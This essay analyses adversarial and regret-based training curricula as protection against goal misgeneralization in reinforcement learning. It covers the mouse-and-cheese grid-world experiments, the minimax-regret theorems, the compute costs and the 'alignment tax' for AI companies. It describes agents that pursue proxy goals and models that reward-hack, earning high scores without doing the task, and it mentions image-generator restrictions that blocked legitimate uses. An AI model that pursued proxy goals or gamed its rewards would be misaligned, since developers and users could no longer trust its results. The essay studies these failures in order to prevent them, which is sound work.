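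In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), two copies of GPT-5.2 compete. One writes environments as Python programs, and the other writes policies, also as programs, to solve them. At each step, COvolve adds the candidate environment on which the current mixture of policies does worst. The mixture is a Nash equilibrium over all the policies so far, which keeps old skills in use.

COvolve doesn't train a language model, so it provides little evidence about the compute needed to train one. Each round of its method requires generating several candidate programs for both the policy and the environment. Every policy also runs in every environment for 100 episodes, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of rounds. Ten rounds require 100 pairs and at least 10,000 episodes, not counting tests of rejected candidates. These episodes take little compute in a grid maze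 but more in a driving simulator.

The adversary in COvolve minimizes return rather than using regret, so its objective doesn't stop it from writing impossible environments. Sygkounas and colleagues prevent this by restricting the designer to hand-written helper functions that guarantee a solution, and they suggest minimax regret as a future improvement. In a driving test in an unfamiliar town, the equilibrium mixture of policies scored 0.71, the latest policy alone 0.62, and an even mixture of all policies 0.13, averaged over two runs. The paper calls the even mixture "UED-Uniform", but it mixes policies at random, and neither baseline draws environments at random.

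Invalid tasks are a more general problem. Before writing their 400 environments by hand, Zeng and colleagues tried to have leading language models write them. The models had trouble writing unambiguous instructions, generators that reliably produce valid and varied problems, and checkers that can handle unexpected answers. The usual scores don't detect such faults. A broken checker that accepts half of all answers at random gives a success rate of 0.5, which produces the highest possible learnability score, and no amount of training will lower that score. A teacher would keep choosing that task, much as it keeps choosing the T-maze with a hidden goal. The developer has to test the checkers separately, and rollout counts don't include that work.

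### More kinds of environment can make training worse

Zeng and colleagues found that training on more environments, from one up to 256, consistently improved results on held-out ones. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, found no steady improvement for multimodal agents, which have to read the state of a task from images. With a fixed compute budget, performance went up and down as agents trained on more of the study's 200 environments.

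Images seem to be part of the reason one model trained on a mixture of environments scored lower than separate models trained on one environment each. It scored 1.3% lower when the environments were converted to text and 10.7% lower with images. With images, the updates from different environments also pulled the weights in opposite directions more often.

They then selected 30 environments that together exercise all the skills they had identified, with little overlap and little conflict between updates. They also tried a curriculum that starts with small tasks and written hints about the image, then enlarges the tasks and removes the hints as the model improves. The table shows scores on held-out environments, first for tasks that take one response and then for those that take several.

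| Training environments | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 / 9.5 | 16.3 / 11.2 |
| All 200 | 17.6 / 8.3 | 19.6 / 12.5 |
| Random 30 | 17.9 / 7.1 | 20.8 / 9.5 |
| Random 30, with curriculum | 18.7 / 9.0 | 22.3 / 10.3 |
| Selected 30 | 21.0 / 12.2 | 23.2 / 17.0 |
| Selected 30, with curriculum | 22.1 / 16.8 | 26.5 / 20.7 |

The paper's summary figures are larger, with an average relative gain of 143.2% for the last row and 43.4% for all 200 environments. Half of that average comes from tests on the kinds of environment used in training, and those kinds differ between rows. On three general image-understanding benchmarks, no method changed the scores by more than about 1.5% on average.

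Choosing the 30 environments well helped more than adding the adaptive curriculum to a random 30. The selection happens once, before training, so the "Selected 30" row uses a fixed distribution that ignores the student's progress. Selection requires 40 recorded attempts in each of the 200 environments, half of them by a stronger model, then labelling by GPT-5 and a comparison of the updates that different environments produce. The fixed training budget doesn't appear to include this work, though a developer could reuse the selection in many later runs. The selection used data from the smaller model and also worked for the larger one.

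## What the extra cost buys against goal misgeneralization

The main safety reason to use an adversarial curriculum, despite the extra compute and samples it needs, is to protect against goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal. A score measures how well an agent does a task, but two agents with the same training score may have learned different goals.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use the example of a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The mouse earns a reward only for reaching the cheese, but in nearly every training maze the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner therefore earns almost as much as one that has learned to go to the cheese. If someone later moves the cheese, the first mouse can still find its way through the maze, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

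DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and could watch an expert do it. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe that it was losing points. The reward was correct throughout, so checking the reward function would not have revealed the problem. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such failures may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes.

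Whether training can correct the mouse depends on how many distinguishing levels the mouse trains on. These are levels where pursuing the proxy goal (the corner) can give a clearly worse result than pursuing the intended goal (the cheese). A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because every shortest path to the corner is also a shortest path to the cheese.

### The two theorems

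Training rarely finds the best policy, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what can go wrong when a policy is within a small ε of the best. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share in deployment. All other levels are non-distinguishing. On each distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return.

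Their theorem about expected return is that if α ≤ ε, some policy π is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both of these conditions:

V(π, Λ_train) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, Λ_train) − ε

V(π, Λ_deploy) < max over π′ of V(π′, Λ_deploy) − βC.

The proof constructs a policy that pursues the proxy goal on every level. This policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α, the share of training levels that are distinguishing. If α is 0.1%, the average loss in training is at most 0.001, but if every deployment level is distinguishing and C is 0.8, the same policy loses more than 0.8 in deployment.

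The theorem proves only that such a policy exists among the near-optimal ones. The policy that training finds depends on what the network learns most easily. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) contains a related result for α = 0. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training, the training process may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one elsewhere.

The theorem about minimax regret starts from a policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable:

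max over θ of Regret(π, θ) ≤ min over π′ of ( max over θ of Regret(π′, θ) ) + ε.

Any such policy satisfies

V(π, Λ_deploy) ≥ max over π′ of V(π′, Λ_deploy) − ε

for every deployment distribution over the same level space, whatever the proxy goal and however rare the distinguishing levels were in training. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level. One policy can then be optimal on all levels, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels.

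Conversely, a policy within ε of optimal under every possible distribution must be within ε of minimax regret. The two properties are therefore equivalent, and the only difficulty is reaching the objective. An ε of 0.01 is a much stricter target for the worst level than for the average. If the teacher only finds levels whose regret is within η of the worst, the permitted loss grows to ε + η, and η can be large if the teacher never finds a distinguishing level.

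The guarantee also weakens when the student can't see the whole level. The permitted loss then grows by the difference between the minimax regret and the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. In the T-maze example from Beukman and colleagues, the minimax regret is 1, so a student could fail completely on the ordinary mazes in the same level space and still satisfy the guarantee.

Low regret doesn't rule out disaster. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure on a level, an expected regret of 0.05 allows the student to fail one attempt in 20, and the reward scale may not reflect how harmful those failures are. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that comparing an agent with the optimum can't distinguish a merely imperfect result from a catastrophic one. They propose comparing it with what would happen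 if nobody deployed an agent.

### What the method assumes

Nobody has to know the proxy goal in advance, but the developer must be able to train on levels that distinguish it from the intended goal once the teacher has found them. This is plausible in a simulator that can put the cheese anywhere, but no choice of levels will help if the simulator can only put it in the corner.

The reward function also has to be correct on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be, since reward functions are most likely to contain mistakes in unusual cases. A regret-based teacher could make the effect of such a mistake worse. If the reward function wrongly rewards some behaviour on a rare level, a student that avoids the behaviour has high measured regret there, so the teacher keeps returning to that level until the student learns it.

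### Experiments in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three tasks on a 13 by 13 grid. In "cheese in the corner", the proxy goal is the top-left corner. In "cheese on a dish", the cheese and a dish usually share a cell, and the proxy goal is the dish. In "keys and chests", the mouse uses one key to open each chest and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for themselves wastes time gathering ones it can't use.

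The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the students on distinguishing levels. The students trained for 200 million steps in the cheese tasks and 400 million in keys and chests, not counting scoring rollouts.

The curricula were robust PLR and ACCEL, each scoring levels by either estimated or exact regret. Estimated regret is the student's best return so far on a level minus its current average return there. Exact regret replaces the best return so far with the highest possible return, which a search algorithm computes for each maze.

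| Task | Share at which uniform randomization learned the intended goal | Regret-based curricula |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | About 10% | All worked at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | About 1% | Most worked at lower shares |
| Keys and chests | About 10% | ACCEL worked at much lower shares with exact regret, but did worse than uniform randomization with estimated regret |

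The students' low scores don't seem to come from being bad at mazes. Those trained with uniform randomization and few distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels, and when they missed the cheese, they often reached the corner or the dish.

The curricula worked by changing what the students practised. The teachers chose distinguishing levels more often than random sampling would have, except in keys and chests with estimated regret. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero. Each of the other combinations failed below some share, and robust PLR with estimated regret was the least robust. Maps of individual students in the corner task also showed that some coped with most cheese positions but failed on a few.

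A teacher that minimized return gave no protection. For most training distributions in the corner task, about 80% of the levels in its buffer were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of random levels with the cheese in the corner. Its students did badly even on ordinary levels.

The benefit also depends on how easy the proxy goal is to learn. In the dish task, the student's input repeated the dish's position in six channels and gave the cheese's position in one. With only one channel for the dish, all methods were fairly robust, including uniform randomization. Adding channels made uniform randomization much more likely to produce students that seek the dish, but had little effect on the curricula. A developer usually doesn't know which features a network will learn most easily, so they will find it hard to tell beforehand whether they need the protection.

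### Why estimated regret failed in keys and chests

In keys and chests, ACCEL with estimated regret took nearly twice as long to train as uniform randomization and was worse at learning the intended goal. The estimate depends on the student's best return so far. A student will sometimes do very well by luck in a maze with ten chests, but this is much less likely with only three, so its best return there can stay far below what is possible. These invented numbers illustrate the effect.

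| Level | Highest possible return | Best return so far | Current average | True regret | Estimated regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 |

The teacher would choose the ordinary level, even though the student could learn far more from the distinguishing one. Editing probably worsens this, because ACCEL makes more copies of the highest-scoring levels. Robust PLR had the same problem to a lesser degree.

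The estimate is less of a problem in the corner task. The student picks its moves partly at random, so a corner-seeking mouse will sometimes reach the cheese. One quick success sets the best return close to the maximum, and the estimate then stays high until the student reaches the cheese reliably.

### How many distinguishing levels each method sees

The paper doesn't report how many distinguishing levels the students met, but its settings allow an estimate. Each batch has 256 levels and 128 steps on each, so 200 million training steps cover

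200,000,000 / 128 ≈ 1.56 million levels.

Robust PLR scores about twice as many new levels in a run.

| Share of distinguishing levels | Seen by uniform randomization | Found by robust PLR |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 156,000 | 310,000 |
| 1% | 15,600 | 31,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,560 | 3,100 |
| 0.01% | 156 | 310 |
| 0.001% | 16 | 31 |

A curriculum works at a tenth of the share that uniform randomization needs, and finding twice as many levels can't explain a difference that large. ACCEL doesn't have that advantage, because at its replay rate it draws about 1.56 million new levels, the same as uniform randomization.

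The methods differ more in what they do after a distinguishing level turns up. If 0.01% of levels are distinguishing, uniform randomization includes one in about every 39 batches of 256 levels, and the student trains on it only once. Robust PLR can replay the level until its score falls, and the low temperature of 0.1 in these experiments concentrates replay on the highest-scoring levels. ACCEL can also make more distinguishing levels by editing those it has found, but in the main experiments its edits never moved the cheese, so it couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

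The extra simulation is therefore used to search for distinguishing levels, and replay reuses the ones it finds. Finding one isn't always enough, because the level also has to be solvable, and with estimated regret the student has to reach the cheese at least once before the level gets a high score.

### Spending the compute on longer training instead

A developer could keep uniform randomization and use the extra compute to train longer. Since the regret-based runs used about three times the simulation and twice the time, a fair comparison would give uniform randomization 400 to 600 million steps.

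Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained with uniform randomization for 1.5 billion steps in the dish task, with three runs per setting. At a share of 0.1%, the students gradually stopped misgeneralizing. At lower shares, additional training gave diminishing returns, and after 1.5 billion steps the students were still less robust than students trained for 200 million steps with most of the regret-based methods. By then, uniform randomization had used 2.5 times as much simulation as the curricula.

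The level counts help explain this result. After 1.5 billion steps at 0.01%, a student has met about 1,170 distinguishing levels, fewer than the 1,560 that weren't enough after 200 million steps at 0.1%. Recovery at 0.1% came between 200 million and 1.5 billion steps, or between 1,560 and 11,700 distinguishing levels. If the number of such levels is what matters, recovery at 0.01% would take between 2 and 15 billion steps, or roughly 7 to 50 hours on the GPU used in the paper, compared with about 80 minutes for a regret-based run.

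Longer training may need even more steps than this count suggests. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, analyse an idealized learner that weighs a policy's regret against its complexity. The learner prefers a simple policy with higher regret until the number of attempts n passes a critical value n*, given by

n* / log n* = (difference in complexity) / (difference in average regret).

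A corner-seeking policy has regret only on distinguishing levels, so making them ten times rarer makes the difference in average regret about ten times smaller. If the right-hand side rises from 1,000 to 10,000, n* increases nearly 13-fold, from about 9,100 to about 117,000. A teacher that puts more distinguishing levels into training would increase the difference in regret and make the switch happen earlier.

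Elliott and colleagues tested the theory in a simplified version of the corner task without inner walls. In one run, they put the cheese at a random position in 60% of levels and in the corner in the rest. The student first moved up or left at random, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the corner region, collecting the cheese if it lay on the way, and only later learned to go straight to the cheese. Their estimate of the policy's complexity rose with each change, averaging about 28, 126 and 329 over 25 runs. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced a corner-seeking agent, even though most training levels had the cheese at a random position. The link between the idealized learner and ordinary training remains unproven, and the experiments used neither rare distinguishing levels nor an adaptive teacher.

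In the published tests, training longer with uniform randomization doesn't replace the curriculum when distinguishing levels are very rare. But the 1.5-billion-step runs covered only the dish task, where uniform randomization needed the smallest share of distinguishing levels.

### Adding the rare cases by hand

A developer who suspects that the mouse is learning to seek the corner can put the cheese elsewhere in more of the mazes. This requires no scoring rollouts or additional training steps. Agents trained with uniform randomization learned the intended goal in all three tasks when about 10% of levels were distinguishing. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, a platform game where the coin is normally at the end of the level and agents otherwise learn to run to the end.

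This takes less compute than any adversarial curriculum, but the developer has to know the proxy goal. Covering every suspected proxy also gets harder as the list grows. If each one needed its own 10% of the levels, ten would fill the whole training mix, unless the same levels could test several at once. A regret-based teacher doesn't need such a list and can stop replaying a kind of level once the student has mastered it.

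A developer can also give the teacher more freedom without naming a proxy. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese to a random cell, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented goal misgeneralization, even when the original distribution contained no such levels. The developer still has to let the cheese's position vary, but doesn't have to suspect that the corner is the proxy.

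Hand-made cases may also cover only part of the problem. In another experiment, the distinguishing levels had the cheese only within a small square around the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. Students trained with uniform randomization did badly for every size of square tested. The curricula increased the share of these levels, and in some cases that was enough for students to learn the intended goal.

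Adding the distinguishing levels late in training could be less effective than including them from the start. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find an object of one colour and shape, then trained them to find another, with 3 million steps in each stage. They compared 108 agents in mazes containing two objects and found that preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the objects rewarded in the two stages shared a feature, agents also learned to value the new feature less than they otherwise would have. By analogy, an agent that already seeks corners may be harder to correct. But Brown and Young changed the rewarded object between stages, so they didn't directly test late correction of a proxy goal.

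### Learnability and language models

Learnability is a popular alternative to estimated regret, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied its effect on goal misgeneralization. There is reason to doubt it would help. Suppose a corner-seeking mouse finds the cheese in 2% of attempts on a distinguishing level and in 50% on a difficult ordinary maze. The distinguishing level has a learnability of 0.02 and the ordinary maze has 0.25, so a teacher using learnability would choose the ordinary maze. If we ignore route length, their regrets are 0.98 and 0.5, so a teacher using regret would choose the distinguishing level.

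Learnability might still work gradually. A mouse heading for the corner will sometimes run into cheese near its path. Levels with cheese there have middling success rates, and training on them could teach the mouse to make longer and longer detours. If the mouse ignores the cheese completely, its success rate away from the corner is close to zero, and the teacher has no such levels to start from. A small experiment with the existing grid worlds could settle this.

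The only direct evidence that regret-based curricula protect against goal misgeneralization appears to come from these three grid worlds. According to DeepMind, goal misgeneralization can occur in any learning system, including language models that learn a task from a few examples. But the reinforcement-learning experiments with language models described earlier measure whether answers are right, and a model can give right answers while pursuing the wrong goal.

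Work on language models addresses other parts of the problem. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, try to detect models that produce the right outputs because they are seeking reward. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, trained models on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits, and the improvements extended beyond the training domains and persisted under adversarial pressure. These results offer some encouragement for adding cases by hand, because people chose which traits to target. They don't show whether a regret-based teacher would find the cases that people overlook.

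## Whether the cost would deter AI companies

A company considering an adversarial curriculum must weigh a cost it can estimate against a safety benefit that researchers have so far shown only in small grid worlds. Alignment researchers have discussed such trade-offs as an "alignment tax" since 2019.

### Where the idea came from

Wiktionary's entry *Alignment Tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano said there may be a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

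Christiano later posted the talk's main slide in *AI alignment landscape* (2019). In a comment there, the researcher Rohin Shah notes that the tax applies to giving an AI the right motivation, not to making it competent. By that division, computation used to prevent goal misgeneralization is part of the tax, while computation used to speed up learning is ordinary development. According to the Effective Altruism Forum entry *Alignment Tax*, Christiano distinguishes two responses. People can find ways to pay the tax, for example by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, or reduce it by improving the algorithms.

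*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) was an early attempt to measure the tax. It tested whether a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant made language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters worse at other work. Small models generally did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt, while large ones did about as well with it as without it. A tax measured on a small model can therefore overstate the tax on a large one. Writing a prompt takes almost no computation, though, so this result covers only lost capability.

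*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, states that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback.

Later that year, Jan Leike divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is lost capability, a development tax is the work and money that go into alignment, and a time-to-deployment tax is delay. Leike would measure lost capability by the extra computation the aligned model needs at each use to catch up. If it always has to make two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, the three additional attempts add 30%. (Leike gives 40% for this case, which counts the original attempt as well.)

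### What the experiments can measure

The development tax combines computation and engineering, which need separate treatment here because the evidence on them is so uneven.

Extra computation is the best-measured part of the cost. Published curricula take between one and about three times as long per policy update as uniform randomization, depending on the method and the hardware. In experiments with equal budgets, the effect on capability ranges from a small loss to a clear gain.

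Delay is harder to judge because it depends on more than the length of the training run. Leike reports that OpenAI's alignment process took about nine months for GPT-3, and that the team could later produce a good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. The first regret-based curriculum for a large language model would probably also take longer than later ones, and we can't estimate that extra time from run times in maze experiments.

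Testing also takes time. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the example of an agent that searches for information over many turns. One training step takes about 50 seconds and one full test takes about 68 minutes, as long as about 82 training steps. Testing every 150 steps would add 54% to the run time, and testing every 500 steps would add 16%. The guide recommends intervals of 500 to 1,000 steps and smaller test sets. But a developer who wants to know whether a curriculum has helped on rare levels needs a larger test set, since a small one may contain no such levels.

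Almost no one has measured the engineering cost. The closest figure is Leike's rough guess that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that work would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, so engineering should be a smaller share of the total cost for companies that train very large models.

### A worked estimate

Let s be the share of total training compute that goes to reinforcement learning in environments, and suppose the curriculum multiplies that part by m. The rest of the bill stays the same, so the total grows by

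s(m − 1).

The table uses m = 2. Its values of s are illustrations, not estimates for any company.

| Share of compute in environments (s) | Increase in total compute | Equivalent in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 20% | 1.2 |
| 32% | 32% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 4.6 |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, and the last column relies on that estimate. At that rate, a company that needs x times as much compute can wait 12 · ln x / ln 6 months for better algorithms to make up the difference. If it needs twice as much, the wait is 4.6 months. The wait would be 3.3 months if efficiency improved twelvefold a year and 7.6 months if it improved threefold.

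If two companies improve at the same rate and only one uses the curriculum, that company stays a fixed time behind the other, about 1.2 months when s = 20%. This delay does not add up from model to model, but it could grow if each company's current model speeds up the development of its next one.

A company that can't buy more compute for environments has to take it from other uses. Suppose 80% of its compute budget goes to pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text, and 20% to environments. Doubling the environment share would cut pretraining by a quarter, from 80% to 60% of the budget.

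The multiplier m equals the relative compute per update times the relative number of updates, so it also depends on how quickly the student learns. If a curriculum doubles the compute per update but the student needs half as many updates, m is 1 and the curriculum requires no extra compute. In the PPO experiments of Foster and colleagues on the MATH problems, prompt selection matched the baseline in about half the time. With s = 20%, an m of 0.51 would lower the bill by about 10%. If generating answers took 80% of the computation, as in the large runs by Khatri and colleagues, m would be about 1.4 and the bill would rise by 7%.

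### How large the environment share is

Public evidence on s is limited. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, says there is little data on scaling up reinforcement learning and thinks the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1 and o3.

Small experiments show the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning, which may differ from the share companies actually spend. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports experiments that stopped pretraining at different points and spent the remaining budget on reinforcement learning. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training and concludes that pretraining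 should get the largest share. It also finds that the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls, so reinforcement learning's share may not keep growing.

The answer also depends on whether the base model's training is counted. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and its gains over 18 months came from later training stages and more reinforcement learning. When a company reuses a base model, most of the additional compute for training a successor may go to reinforcement learning. For the decision to train that successor, s could therefore be far higher than it would be if all earlier training were counted too.

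Counting arithmetic operations can also understate the financial cost, because reinforcement learning uses hardware less efficiently. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that chips run at 15–35% of their peak speed during pretraining and 5–20% during reinforcement learning. If we use the geometric mean of each range's endpoints, reinforcement learning that uses 20% of the operations accounts for 36% of the spending. Their appendix uses a lower range for reinforcement learning, 1–10%, which would raise that share to 64%.

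The extra cost of an adversarial curriculum looks smaller when compared with a company's total research and development compute spending. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A curriculum that made the final run 20% more expensive would therefore add 1.9% to OpenAI's total and 4.5% to MiniMax's.

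However, this counts only the final run, and a new method also needs experiments. If a company did 60 tuning runs, as Rutherford and colleagues did for their navigation task, each using 1% of the compute of the final environment training, tuning would add another 12% to the cost of the final run when s = 20%. *What Broke & Why* recommends reserving an additional 20–30% of the budget for failed runs. That reserve grows with the cost of each run.

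More detailed reporting would replace much of this guesswork. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) recommends that papers report separately the compute used for generating answers, updating the model and evaluating rewards. An outsider could then estimate m for a method that generates more answers per update, which a single total doesn't allow.

### What companies disclose about environments

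The fullest public account of company practice comes from Barber and Denain's interviews with 18 people at environment suppliers, smaller AI labs and leading ones. They also cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement-learning environments in the following year. For comparison, they put OpenAI's projected research compute spending for 2026 at about $19 billion.

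A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a few complex programming tasks cost $20,000. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while an accurate copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. Barber and Denain also cite Mechanize's estimate that companies spend about $2,400 on compute per task during training.

Doubling the compute per task raises the combined cost of the task and its compute from $2,600 to $5,000 (92%) for a $200 task, and from $4,400 to $6,800 (55%) for a $2,000 task. When tasks are expensive to make, the extra rollouts are a smaller part of the total, but discarding a task after scoring it wastes more money, whereas a maze teacher can reject thousands of levels for almost nothing.

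Other spending figures cover broader categories. The data company Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build AI models, according to reporting by The Information relayed in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (2026). Mercor also sells human feedback and model evaluations. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with US data-labelling firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

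Companies already choose tasks by difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want the model to solve a task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One interviewee suggested replacing tasks once the success rate reaches about 70%. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reports that it trained its Composer 2.5 model on harder tasks and generated more complex environments. In their survey of agent environments, Li and colleagues describe adapting difficulty to the model as one of three main ways to develop environments over time.

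All of these practices aim at capability, and Barber and Denain describe no regret-based curriculum for preventing goal misgeneralization. Some companies may still use one, since Barber and Denain list keeping training priorities confidential among the reasons for building environments in-house.

### Safety costs that companies have accepted or refused

OpenAI paid a substantial development tax on InstructGPT and benefited commercially. Early versions became somewhat worse at answering questions and translating, and OpenAI recovered most of the lost ability by mixing pretraining data into the later training. Leike reports that most customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size. In one human evaluation, people preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The alignment work made the product easier to use, so OpenAI had a reason besides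 safety to pay for it.

OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 is a less encouraging case. OpenAI launched it with restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses, and two less restricted competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike cautions that the products differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not have been the cause.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's October filing for a stock-market listing as a commitment to accept the safety burden of hosting outside evaluators, but not that of slowing its development unless the whole industry does. On this reading, Anthropic also expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to use AI to improve its own AI.

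An adversarial curriculum resembles InstructGPT if it makes the model more useful, and the slowdown if it only uses up compute. Unlike the restrictions on DALL·E 2, it wouldn't necessarily be noticed by users. Leike warns that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, but that cost recurs every time someone uses the model, while a company pays for a curriculum once per model. If training makes up a quarter of the compute a model uses over its lifetime, a curriculum that increases training compute by 20% raises the lifetime total by 5%.

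### Reasons to expect adoption, and reasons to doubt it

The strongest reason to expect companies to adopt adversarial curricula is that they already want to make better use of their training tasks. They pay for tasks of suitable difficulty, and reinforcement learning has become a major source of progress. Companies would have reason to use a teacher that improved a model's average performance even without considering safety. If the teacher also trained the model on rare situations where a proxy goal fails, the company and its customers would get some protection against those failures.

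The tax may also be easier to accept for models a company uses internally. Leike argues that an AI doing alignment research doesn't compete for customers, so poorer performance per unit of compute matters less. If the research would otherwise cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Delay still matters, since safety research has to keep up with more capable models.

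However, compute is scarce. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. A research team therefore has to weigh an adversarial curriculum against other uses of the same processors, such as a longer training run or a larger model. Uniform sampling with a few simple filters was also competitive with adversarial curricula in the maze, robot and language-model experiments.

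According to 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article about the Chinese data industry, model developers have become more careful about whether training data is worth buying. They now calculate the return on the data they buy and run ablations, removing one component to see whether results get worse. Some have blacklisted suppliers over disorganized data.

In Rutherford and colleagues' navigation experiments, methods with similar average scores differed on the worst levels. A company whose ablation measured only average success would see no benefit from a safety curriculum's extra rollouts and would remove them, even if they improved performance on the worst levels. It would need a test set with enough rare cases to detect the difference, and it would have to care about the result.

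Faulty rewards are another obstacle. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently said that the most important quality of an environment is resistance to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task. A regret-based teacher keeps returning to tasks where a faulty reward favours cheating, so a company would have to check its graders on the unusual tasks that the teacher selects most often.

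The lack of a demonstrated benefit in large language models probably matters more than the cost. No published experiment shows how much less often such a model would pursue a wrong goal if a company increased training compute by 20% to use an adversarial curriculum. Without such a result, even a company willing to pay for safety might prefer to use the compute for another safety method with better evidence.

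### Adopting the speed and leaving out the search

Companies could also adopt adaptive task selection without getting the safety benefit. The rules Barber and Denain describe take little compute and suit fast learning, but they tend to remove the levels the safety case depends on.

Take the requirement of at least one success in 64 attempts. Suppose a model that pursues a proxy goal still gets the intended result by accident on 0.1% of attempts at a distinguishing task. The chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

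1 − 0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 6%.

The filter would reject the task 94% of the time, even though a model with the right goal might always succeed. With 128 attempts, it would still reject the task 88% of the time. If a model succeeds by accident on 1% of attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success 47% of the time.

The developer's rule is sensible because a task the model never solves may be impossible. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees would keep such a task only if another person had solved it without seeing the solution. This check provides evidence that a much better result is possible, which the usual regret estimates lack. A task that a person solves and the model never does has high regret. But the check takes skilled labour for each task, so a company that only wants faster learning may prefer to drop the task.

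If a company permanently removes tasks once the model solves 70% of them, it can't notice when the model later forgets how to do them. Prioritized level replay revisits old levels partly for this reason.

Searching for rare tasks also costs more when people write the tasks. If one task in 10,000 distinguishes the intended goal from a proxy, a company would have to buy about 10,000 tasks to get one, for $2 million to $20 million in total. Even the full $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed would buy only 500,000 to 5 million tasks at these prices, including 5 to 50 distinguishing tasks if the share is one in 100,000. At that share, Robust PLR finds about 31 distinguishing tasks in a maze experiment that takes 80 minutes on one GPU.

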